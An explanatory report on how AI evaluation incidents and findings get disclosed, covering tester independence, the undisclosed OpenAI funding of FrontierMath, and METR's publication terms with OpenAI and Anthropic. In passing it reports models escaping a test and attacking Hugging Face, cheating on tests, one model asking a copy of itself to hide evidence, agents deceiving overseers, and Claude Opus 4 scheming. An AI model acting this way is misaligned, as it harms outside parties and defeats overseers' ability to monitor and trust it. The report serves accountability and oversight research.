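# Who discloses AI evaluation incidents, and when: developers, outside testers and governments

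## Who tests AI models, and what disclosing an incident involves

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards withstand attack. The companies that train the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, run these tests themselves and also give models to outside organisations for testing, often before release. Occasionally a test goes wrong and affects people who had no part in it. In July 2026, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Someone then has to tell the affected organisation, and perhaps a government and the public. No general rule determines who does this, how soon, or in whose words. Contracts between developers and testers settle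 some of these questions, a few laws settle a little more, and the rest is left to habit.

### Why developers let outsiders test

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it uses outside tests to check its own safety claims, catch blind spots and guard against "self-confirmation". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, gives similar reasons and adds that outside testers may have expertise a developer lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer competes on speed and market position while also judging whether its own model is too risky to release, and that its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. It also notes that British and American state institutes found problems before release that developers then fixed. In *Helping build shared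 standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits those two institutes with "concrete improvements in our systems".

Testers sometimes get a more dangerous model than the public does. A released model refuses many harmful requests, and testers can't learn from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore gave versions with and without safety mitigations to the organisations testing cybersecurity and biosafety. Some experts worked with a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones.

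Tools and budget also affect what a model can do. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI cites a British test on simulated computer networks. Raising the model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A tester who wants to know the worst a model can do will therefore remove its refusals, supply good tools and let it work for a long time. This is a sound way to measure what the model can do, but if the test environment has a security flaw, it is also close to the most dangerous way to run the model.

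### Who the outsiders are

Some testers are nonprofits, such as METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can finish on their own, and Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks. Others are commercial firms, such as the security company Irregular. Apollo Research tests models for deception and scheming. Since GPT-5, Apollo and METR have read the written reasoning of OpenAI's models as part of their tests.

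State bodies also test models, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI gives priority to chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society such as manipulation of people's beliefs, and models that act autonomously. Britain and the United States belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which has brought together nine countries and the European Union since November 2024.

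Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do the testing alone, because most struggle to hire and keep specialists. They also want the state to supervise private testers, because they fear audits would otherwise become "compliance theater". They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few got early access to models.

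### What counts as an incident

An evaluation incident is an event during the testing of an AI model that affects, or could have affected, people or systems outside the test, or that shows the test was not under control. The definition includes near misses because they are often early warnings of real failures, a lesson Brundage and colleagues take from aviation and nuclear power. For example, a model that gets out of its test environment without affecting anything still reveals a weakness in the containment.

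A bad test result is different from an incident, because the test itself worked as intended. According to OpenAI's playbook, UK AISI experts looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.5 found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied.

METR's test of GPT-5.4 is closer to the boundary between a test result and an incident. At first the model seemed able to finish tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that it had completed some of them by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. Cheating inside the test environment is a result to report, but it would have been an incident if the model had accessed someone else's server to get the answers.

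Not every break-in at a testing organisation counts as an evaluation incident. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models earlier in the year and had later probed its public-facing systems. This was an ordinary security breach because no model under test caused it.

### Four audiences and four dates

Disclosure has up to four audiences, and a company can tell one promptly without telling another. The other parties to the test need the facts to stop the run and repair the environment, so the tester tells the developer or the developer tells the tester. The affected party, meaning the person or organisation outside the test whose systems or data the model reached, needs them to check its logs, change its passwords and warn its customers. An authority can look for patterns across companies. The public can judge whether to trust the developer and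 the tester with the next model.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) counts the concepts themselves among the core challenges in this area, and its slides list incident response separately from incident reporting. In its definitions, incident response happens in real time and involves internal teams and affected parties, with information going in both directions. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a government body, made after the event and within a set period. Doing one does not fulfill the other, so a company could file a report required by statute on time without telling the victim what happened.

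An incident also has up to four dates: when the model acted (occurrence), when somebody noticed (detection), when the affected party was told (notice), and when the incident was made public (publication). "Disclosure lag" can mean the time between several pairs of these dates, and the choice of pair makes a large difference to how quick a disclosure appears.

In a hypothetical case, a testing firm gives an unreleased model a capture-the-flag test, a security exercise in which the model must find hidden information on a simulated target. The simulated network is connected to the internet by mistake, and the model gets into a small bookshop's server.

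| Date | Event | Days since occurrence | Days since detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Occurrence: the model enters the server | 0 | – |
| 10 June | Detection: the firm rereads old transcripts and finds the entry | 101 | 0 |
| 12 June | Notice: the firm telephones the bookshop | 103 | 2 |
| 20 June | Publication: the firm posts an account | 111 | 10 |

The firm told the bookshop within two days of detecting the incident, but more than three months after it happened, so each could truthfully cite a different delay. The delay from detection measures only how fast the firm acted once it knew, while the delay from occurrence also depends on how closely it was monitoring. A tester that rarely reads its transcripts (the records of a model's actions and reasoning) can still have an excellent record if delays are counted from detection.

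How long disclosure took also depends on whose detection is counted. IAPS dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, but OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, so a count from detection starts several days later for the developer than for the victim.

### Who controls the text

A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model normally wants to read what they write before it is published. This pre-publication review has three levels of strength.

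The weakest is a right to comment, where the developer reads a draft and points out errors, but the tester decides what to change. Brundage and colleagues favour something like this, with the company's objections published where appropriate so that readers can see how the auditors answered them.

A redaction right goes further, letting the developer remove specified non-public information but not change the conclusions. METR describes roughly this arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report, saying the companies approved which non-public evidence appeared but "had no editorial control".

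Approval gives the developer the most control, because nothing is published without its consent. This amounts to editorial control (the power to change or block what a report concludes), even if the developer never uses it.

The contract clauses that OpenAI published in 2025 allow testers to use their work for research if they submit it "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says the review is meant to check confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after such a review. But the clauses do not limit the grounds for refusal. They also define confidential information broadly, to include the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement.

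If a tester discovered that an unreleased model had entered a stranger's server, the evidence would be model output and therefore confidential under those clauses. One clause allows disclosures that a law or a court requires, but none allows the tester to warn the victim. OpenAI calls the clauses illustrative, so the full contracts may well provide for this, and a developer seems unlikely to sue over such a warning. Still, a careful tester would ask the developer first, which would delay the warning.

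METR has written that all its first work on GPT-4 and Claude was under non-disclosure agreements, and that it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found.

A developer's right to redact a report can also come close to a right to approve it. If everything a model wrote before release counts as non-public, a developer entitled to redact non-public information can remove most of a report's substance while leaving its conclusions formally intact. One remedy is for the tester to describe the cuts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

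### What independence consists of

When people call a tester independent, they are referring to control of the text, payment, access, scope and whether the tester depends on being invited back. A tester can be very independent in one of these respects and barely independent in another.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or as free use of its models, and says that none of it depends on results. Some assessors decline it. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations but accepts access and tokens. Brundage and colleagues want testers to avoid relying on a single client for much of their revenue. They mention limits from other fields of 10 or 15% of annual fees from one client, but concede that testers may find these hard to keep to because there are so few leading developers to work for.

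Access is what the tester can see and run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR's list of what an incident inquiry needs includes running the models involved, seeing complete transcripts or environments, and interviewing staff.

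Scope means the dates, models and questions an investigator may examine under the agreement. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance. METR acknowledges, however, that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months, and that a smaller first inquiry could get the basic facts out sooner.

A tester's dependence on being invited back is the hardest part to spot, because no contract needs to mention it. Twelve of the fifteen entries on METR's list of model evaluations are partnerships with a developer. The three without company involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can test a downloadable model without permission, but they need the developer to give them access to an unreleased one. This is why Brundage and colleagues think it is not enough for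 payment to be independent of results. The tester may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on them. State institutes face a similar problem wherever developers cooperate with them voluntarily.

Critics have also attacked some testers for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, as Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026).

### Reasons to speak and reasons to stay quiet

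An incident embarrasses a developer, may expose it to lawsuits, and is hard to describe without revealing something about an unreleased product. But whoever publishes first can choose how to describe the cause, for example as "misconfiguration", which attributes it to someone's network settings, or as "misalignment", which means the model pursued ends its developer did not intend. And if the victim has already noticed the attack, the incident will probably become public anyway.

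Testers depend on a reputation for careful work, so they have more reason to report a developer's failure than a hole in their own test environment. They also have to consider whether the developer will invite them back. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors typically have far less capital than developers and may face liability out of proportion to their fees, which could lead them to decline work on the riskiest systems. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as well as developers. A published transcript can reveal the test, and the next model may then be trained on the answers.

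The affected party may want to be warned immediately but want no publicity, or none until it has repaired the flaw that the model used. Waiting for the repair is a good reason for delay, since details of an unpatched flaw help attackers. Even the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which argued for maximum transparency in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, would withhold some information. UK AISI's summary of the piece mentions datasets on chemical, biological and cyber hazards, and insights into jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

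If a flaw is still unpatched, that is a reason to delay publication but also to contact the victim early. It is a much stronger reason to withhold the technique than to withhold the fact that an incident happened, because a developer can usually disclose that fact in two sentences without helping anyone repeat the incident.

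## Epoch AI and OpenAI: the undisclosed funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

Besides restricting what a tester may say about a model, a contract can stop the tester from saying who is paying for the test. This happened with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to measure AI models. OpenAI commissioned the problems, owned them and had most of the solutions, but Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. This harmed mathematicians who had written problems without knowing who would get them, and readers who thought the benchmark was independent of the companies it measured.

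### From the launch to the first acknowledgement

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, such as a large number or a symbolic expression, and the chance of guessing it is below 1%. Epoch tested six leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

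Much of the benchmark's appeal was that its problems were new and unpublished, so they could not have appeared in any model's training data. Epoch had contractors sign non-disclosure agreements and instructed them not to email problems or put them into online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The post also quotes a news article from the previous November, which said the questions were kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

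The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper on the preprint server arXiv do not mention OpenAI. The fifth, dated 20 December 2024, thanks OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The public therefore learned of OpenAI's involvement 42 days after Epoch announced the benchmark. On the day of that disclosure, OpenAI also announced o3, a new reasoning model, with a record FrontierMath score that Fortune (2025) puts at just over 25%.

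The new line mentioned OpenAI's "support", which could mean many things, as one forum reader pointed out. It did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems or could read them. Those facts came out in January, after an Epoch contractor had complained in the LessWrong post. Later accounts sometimes merge the two dates. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the disclosure of both the funding and the access on the day of the o3 announcement, while Epoch's own statement puts only the funding disclosure on that day.

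### What the contract forbade

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing" the source of the money and OpenAI's access to much of the dataset until around the launch of o3. He called Epoch's lack of openness a mistake. In hindsight, he said, Epoch should have negotiated harder and refused any agreement that kept this information from the contributors.

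Later that month Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a more exact account. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The agreement did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

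These two accounts are consistent if the contract kept OpenAI's name and access confidential, but not the fact that an AI company was paying. Epoch told some of the mathematicians that a lab was funding them, without naming it. Others heard nothing, and the contractor who wrote the post believed that even some named authors of the paper didn't know. The confidentiality clause explains why the public didn't know, but it doesn't fully explain why these contributors didn't, because Epoch could have told them about industry funding without breaking the contract.

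OpenAI chose when the funding was disclosed, and Epoch's statement gives no reason for the delay. One commenter wondered whether the delay was malicious or careless, since the secrecy was bound to end and would look bad when it did.

Hiding a relationship does a different kind of damage from hiding a result. Readers may discount a tester's report if they know that the developer can review it, but readers who don't know about the contract have no reason to do so, or to ask what else the contract contains. Epoch kept the right to test any model on the problems and publish what it found, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) seems too strong when it argues that behaviour like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The conflict of interest was still real, and it was hidden from the people best placed to object to it.

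Commenters on the forum disagreed about which part mattered most. One objected only to the concealment, not to Epoch taking OpenAI's money or to OpenAI having the solutions. Another thought the hidden funding was fairly minor, but came to think it a big deal that Epoch had presented the benchmark as closed to every developer when OpenAI had it. A third wrote that some contributors had probably believed they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, but had instead given a developer a better target.

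### What OpenAI could see

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and has the statements and solutions for all but 50. For those 50, OpenAI gets only the statements. Epoch keeps back the solutions to this holdout set so that it can check a developer's scores. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, so OpenAI can prevent rivals from getting the same advantage.

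Epoch's staff described the holdout set in three different ways within about a week. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed and OpenAI had not seen it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it and that OpenAI's model would be tested on problems it had not seen before. Epoch's formal statement then said that Epoch was finalising the set and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements.

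The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, concluded that withholding only the solutions from OpenAI did not create a real holdout set. He argued that if Epoch can find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI can pay others to do the same. He is right that a company determined to cheat could do this. But it would take a deliberate and expensive effort involving people who might later talk, whereas solutions already on a company's servers can end up in training data by accident.

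Epoch's only protection against that risk was what Besiroglu called a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. Several commenters told Epoch to get the promise in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because it was unclear how anyone would check it and because people often train on data without noticing.

A ban on training also leaves a large gap, because a developer can still use the problems to guide development without training on them. Developers try out many small or partly trained models and keep the changes that raise their scores. A developer with a good test in-house can score every one of these models. If Epoch alone had held the problems, OpenAI would have got scores only for the models it submitted. FrontierMath is well suited to this use because its grading is automatic. *First Proof*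 (2026), which introduces a rival set of research problems, notes that automatic grading also makes FrontierMath's problems suitable for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI publicly denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The denial is plausible, since OpenAI had not had the problems for long when it announced o3. But readers had no way to check it, and they had just learned about the secrecy clause.

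### Two scores for o3

OpenAI ran the December test of o3 itself. In January Glazer wrote that Epoch could not vouch for the 25% score until it had done its own evaluation. He personally believed the score was genuine, because OpenAI had no incentive to lie about internal results. Romer thought this was naive. He argued that in a winner-take-all market, a company can benefit from a lie even if it lasts only long enough for the company to get ahead. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

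He was wrong about that, at least for the public version of o3. Epoch published its result, about 10%, on 18 April 2025, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that the model had done worse than OpenAI originally stated.

Several differences between the two tests help explain the gap. OpenAI and Epoch AI tested different versions of o3. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said that the released model was smaller. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software and tools around a model) or let the model compute for longer. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. OpenAI's announcement had included a second,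 lower score for o3 of 10% or less, which is close to what Epoch found.

Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each factor contributed to the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. The gap is poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. A model that had memorised them would probably have retained some at release and done well on Epoch's test too, since OpenAI had most of the solutions to that test. A stronger criticism is that OpenAI publicised a high score from a private run on a test it owned, and the model it later released scored far lower when Epoch ran the test.

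### Ownership, access and disclosure in 2026

In its January 2025 statement, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It has largely done so. The original announcement now includes a conflict of interest statement saying that OpenAI fully owns the 300 questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's current page, says that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it.

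Epoch AI also publishes a list of its funders. It includes OpenAI's original contract and two more from 2026, one of them for an audit of FrontierMath's data. The list gives amounts for most donations but none for contracts, so the price OpenAI paid is still undisclosed. One forum reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that building the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

Figures on OpenAI's access to FrontierMath are now public. The benchmark has a main set, called Tiers 1–3, and a harder research-level set called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how much access OpenAI had in early 2026, and how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on those Epoch held out.

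| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problem statements OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, solutions known to OpenAI | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, held out | 42% | 55% |

The Tier 4 arrangement answers Romer's objection, because OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions of the 20 held-out problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those 20 than on the 28 that OpenAI had. It did worse on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, but Epoch says neither difference is statistically significant. The earlier GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems and 5 of the other 28, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as "no evidence of over-fitting". These results make crude cheating unlikely for the 2026 models, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage, and they don't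 show what happened with o3.

Epoch kept all but a handful of the problems private, so mathematicians at large could not catch the errors in them. In 2024 Epoch rechecked a random sample and estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In June 2026, after an AI-assisted review, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and kept 338 problems in the set.

Epoch still accepts money from companies whose models it tests, which METR declines to do, but it now describes the terms. xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, and Epoch says it signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. When Epoch tested a Google system in 2026, its staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the developers saw neither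 the problems nor the system's work in progress. OpenAI's December 2024 score for o3 was produced without such protections.

Epoch has also built newer benchmarks from problems that no one has solved, so there are no solutions to pass to a sponsor. Epoch alone owns FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in full in July 2026, and it sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the pilot version, commits it to offering that access uniformly and giving no company exclusive rights. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI was the only buyer at the July launch. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, published all 68 of their problems along with the testing software. A sponsor would gain little from private access to a test like that, though readers would still need to know who had paid for it.

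## METR and Apollo Research: what testers may publish about a developer's model

Epoch AI's contract kept OpenAI's name from the public. METR and Apollo Research say which developers they work with, so their readers know that a contract exists. The important question is then how much the contract allows the tester to write about the model, which METR often answers in a "note on independence" at the top of its evaluation reports. The terms in these notes differ between OpenAI and Anthropic, and they changed a good deal between 2025 and 2026.

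### OpenAI's right of approval

In November 2025 METR published a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and had received sensitive information, so "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". Lawyers might well need to check for trade secrets, but it is less obvious why communications staff should approve a safety assessment.

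METR addresses that suspicion in a footnote. It thinks it reasonable for a developer to make sure that a tester doesn't leak its intellectual property, and it had "an informal understanding" with OpenAI that the review would go no further. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it concedes that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

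The contract clauses that OpenAI published in 2025 give it the same power. So OpenAI has a broad veto, which it has informally agreed to use narrowly. That kind of agreement is least reliable when a tester finds something the developer badly wants to suppress, which is also when readers most need the agreement to hold.

In an online comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions from METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato repeated that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

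The checklist is a set of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm, for example that it did not train the model to hide its reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. In the Codex-Max report, METR summarized OpenAI's answers and said it had not verified them. Readers of that report had to trust that OpenAI had used its veto sparingly and had told METR the truth.

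OpenAI also controlled the schedule. It gave METR an early version of Codex-Max on 4 November and another on 7 November, which it confirmed as final on 11 November. On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Controlling the schedule can be an effective way for a developer to limit a report without changing its text, though nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to do so.

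METR's June summary of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) has the same note and almost the same footnote. This time OpenAI approved some embarrassing material. The model cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on the length of task it could finish in half its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR had not detected a higher rate of cheating in any public model it had tested with the same software.

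METR also wrote that OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A company that used its veto to protect its image would probably have cut that sentence. METR found the incidents partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught them and told METR about them. But the published account of those attempts is only one sentence long and gives no dates or numbers.

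The veto also weakens once a model is released. METR says it can freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public, so it could rerun its tests on the released model and write what it liked. OpenAI still controls whether METR can publish what it learned from its special access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that access included a version with its safeguards removed, the model's raw reasoning and reports of internal incidents.

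### Anthropic's risk reports, and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic tried a different arrangement in 2025. It wrote its own report on "sabotage risk", the danger that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 will act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and asked METR to criticise it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on 28 October, ten weeks after METR received a draft of Anthropic's report.

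METR saw both the full report and the version with Anthropic's proposed cuts. It also saw an internal critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on whether the cuts were fair, as long as the comments did not reveal the cut material.

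METR judged the cuts on their extent, Anthropic's stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements. The cuts, which METR found small, concerned how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. The public version marked where each cut was made. METR accepted that the removed material would have helped competitors or people seeking to misuse the models.

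METR asked for one change. The argument that Opus 4 was safe relied partly on the model not being dramatically more capable than earlier ones, and Anthropic had redacted the evidence for this. METR considered these the only redactions that affected its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic at least disclosed in the final report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, and it added some details on how Opus 4.1 differed.

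Both texts went through several drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of the issues in the published version are new, and Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier ones. The most useful correction concerned training that might have taught the models to hide their reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that the pressure to do so was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised the report and later published information on the subject alongside another model.

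The drawback is that the public sees a report that has already been improved and a milder review of it. METR gives the number of issues in the earlier draft but doesn't list the ones that disappeared. The tradeoff still seems worthwhile in this case, because nobody outside Anthropic could have found the mistake about training from the published text alone.

METR could not check everything it was told. It is not allowed to publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist. It tried to test those answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had done only one interview by the time it published. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication because the two organisations had a mutual non-disclosure agreement. METR says that Anthropic changed nothing, and that here too they had an informal understanding that the review was only about confidentiality.

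Later reviews fixed some of these problems. If a developer can revise its report after the review, the reviewer can end up endorsing text it never saw. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed two dated versions and promised a new review if the public text changed in any way that affected its opinion.

In May, METR published a plainly adverse review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR (2026) wrote. It published its original review with an updated one and an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed, which they could not do in 2025. METR had more information than the public did, and in the updated review it mentions five passages missing from the public version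 of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Summaries inside the system card

When METR tests a new Claude model before release, its summary appears in Anthropic's system card, the document on tests and risks that accompanies the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, in September, METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic then "had the opportunity to review and edit the text", and METR signed off on the result (METR, 2026). METR had described the same terms three weeks earlier for Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026).

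Anthropic could edit the text, but METR had to sign it, so Anthropic could not attribute a conclusion to METR without its agreement. Readers still can't tell which sentences Anthropic edited. The evaluation was also narrow. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5, used five tasks, and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

A developer can also describe the tester's work in its own words elsewhere in the same document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states in its opening summary that the model remains far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR had written that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Both statements can be true, but someone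 who reads only the summary will probably think outsiders checked more than they did.

The text comes out with the system card, so it has to wait for the launch. On 9 November, METR (2026) published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 that dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier. By the time of publication, METR had completed a much deeper assessment of Anthropic, and it referred readers to that instead.

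### Four companies in one report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, independently of any model launch. The report assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could act against their developers' wishes, and all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes regular assessments of a whole company as much more promising than assessments of one model at its release.

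METR also wrote a private report for each company, which can include findings that METR cannot publish. The companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, so it may omit evidence that a company has read in full.

The report became known for its collection of incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived the people they worked for, or both. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about the report, counts 44 incidents. METR drew them from public documents such as system cards, its own tests, and private reports by the companies. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It graded each incident for overreach and for deception on a four-level scale, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

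Participating companies privately shared only two of the incidents on METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* page, and METR doesn't name the companies. The report mostly gathered and graded incidents that somebody had already published or that METR had seen for itself. That was useful, because incidents scattered through long system cards are easy to miss, but it drew few unpublished incidents out of companies. The four companies may have had few others worth reporting, or they may have held them back. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

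Anonymity probably helped get those two incidents published. It also means that nobody can ask the company what it did next, and an outsider whose systems were involved might not recognise the case.

### Conclusions without the evidence

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators instead of the public, and they publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR was to publish the results of its risk assessments.

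The first results appeared on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content.

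A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had the same terms. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. Despite the redaction right, METR also said it was plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

These terms are better than OpenAI's approval clause because the tester's right to speak about the cuts no longer depends on the developer's goodwill. But they may still leave readers with little evidence. In the 2025 sabotage review, the cuts were small and METR could vouch for them. A year later, most of the best evidence was cut, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders can't choose between without seeing the evidence.

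In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that transparent evidence matters more for AI than it might elsewhere. She says the science of how people could lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims that an outsider could simply verify or refute. An accountant's short opinion means something because other accountants would apply the same rules to the same books. Without such rules, a conclusion about AI risk is mostly the tester's judgement, and others need the evidence to tell whether that judgement is good.

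The table compares the terms in order of date.

| Published | Subject | Developer's power over METR's text | Outcome, according to METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's sabotage report | Review before publication | No modifications |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Review and approval | Conclusions and tone unchanged |
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | Approval of non-public evidence only | Two incidents from companies, unnamed |
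| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approval | Conclusions and tone unchanged |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Review and editing | METR signed off on the final text |
| November 2026 | AI research at Anthropic | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

### Advice against release

Apollo Research reached a harsher verdict than any of these. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published this advice in the system card that accompanied the model's launch that May, and said it had since fixed a fault in the version Apollo tested.

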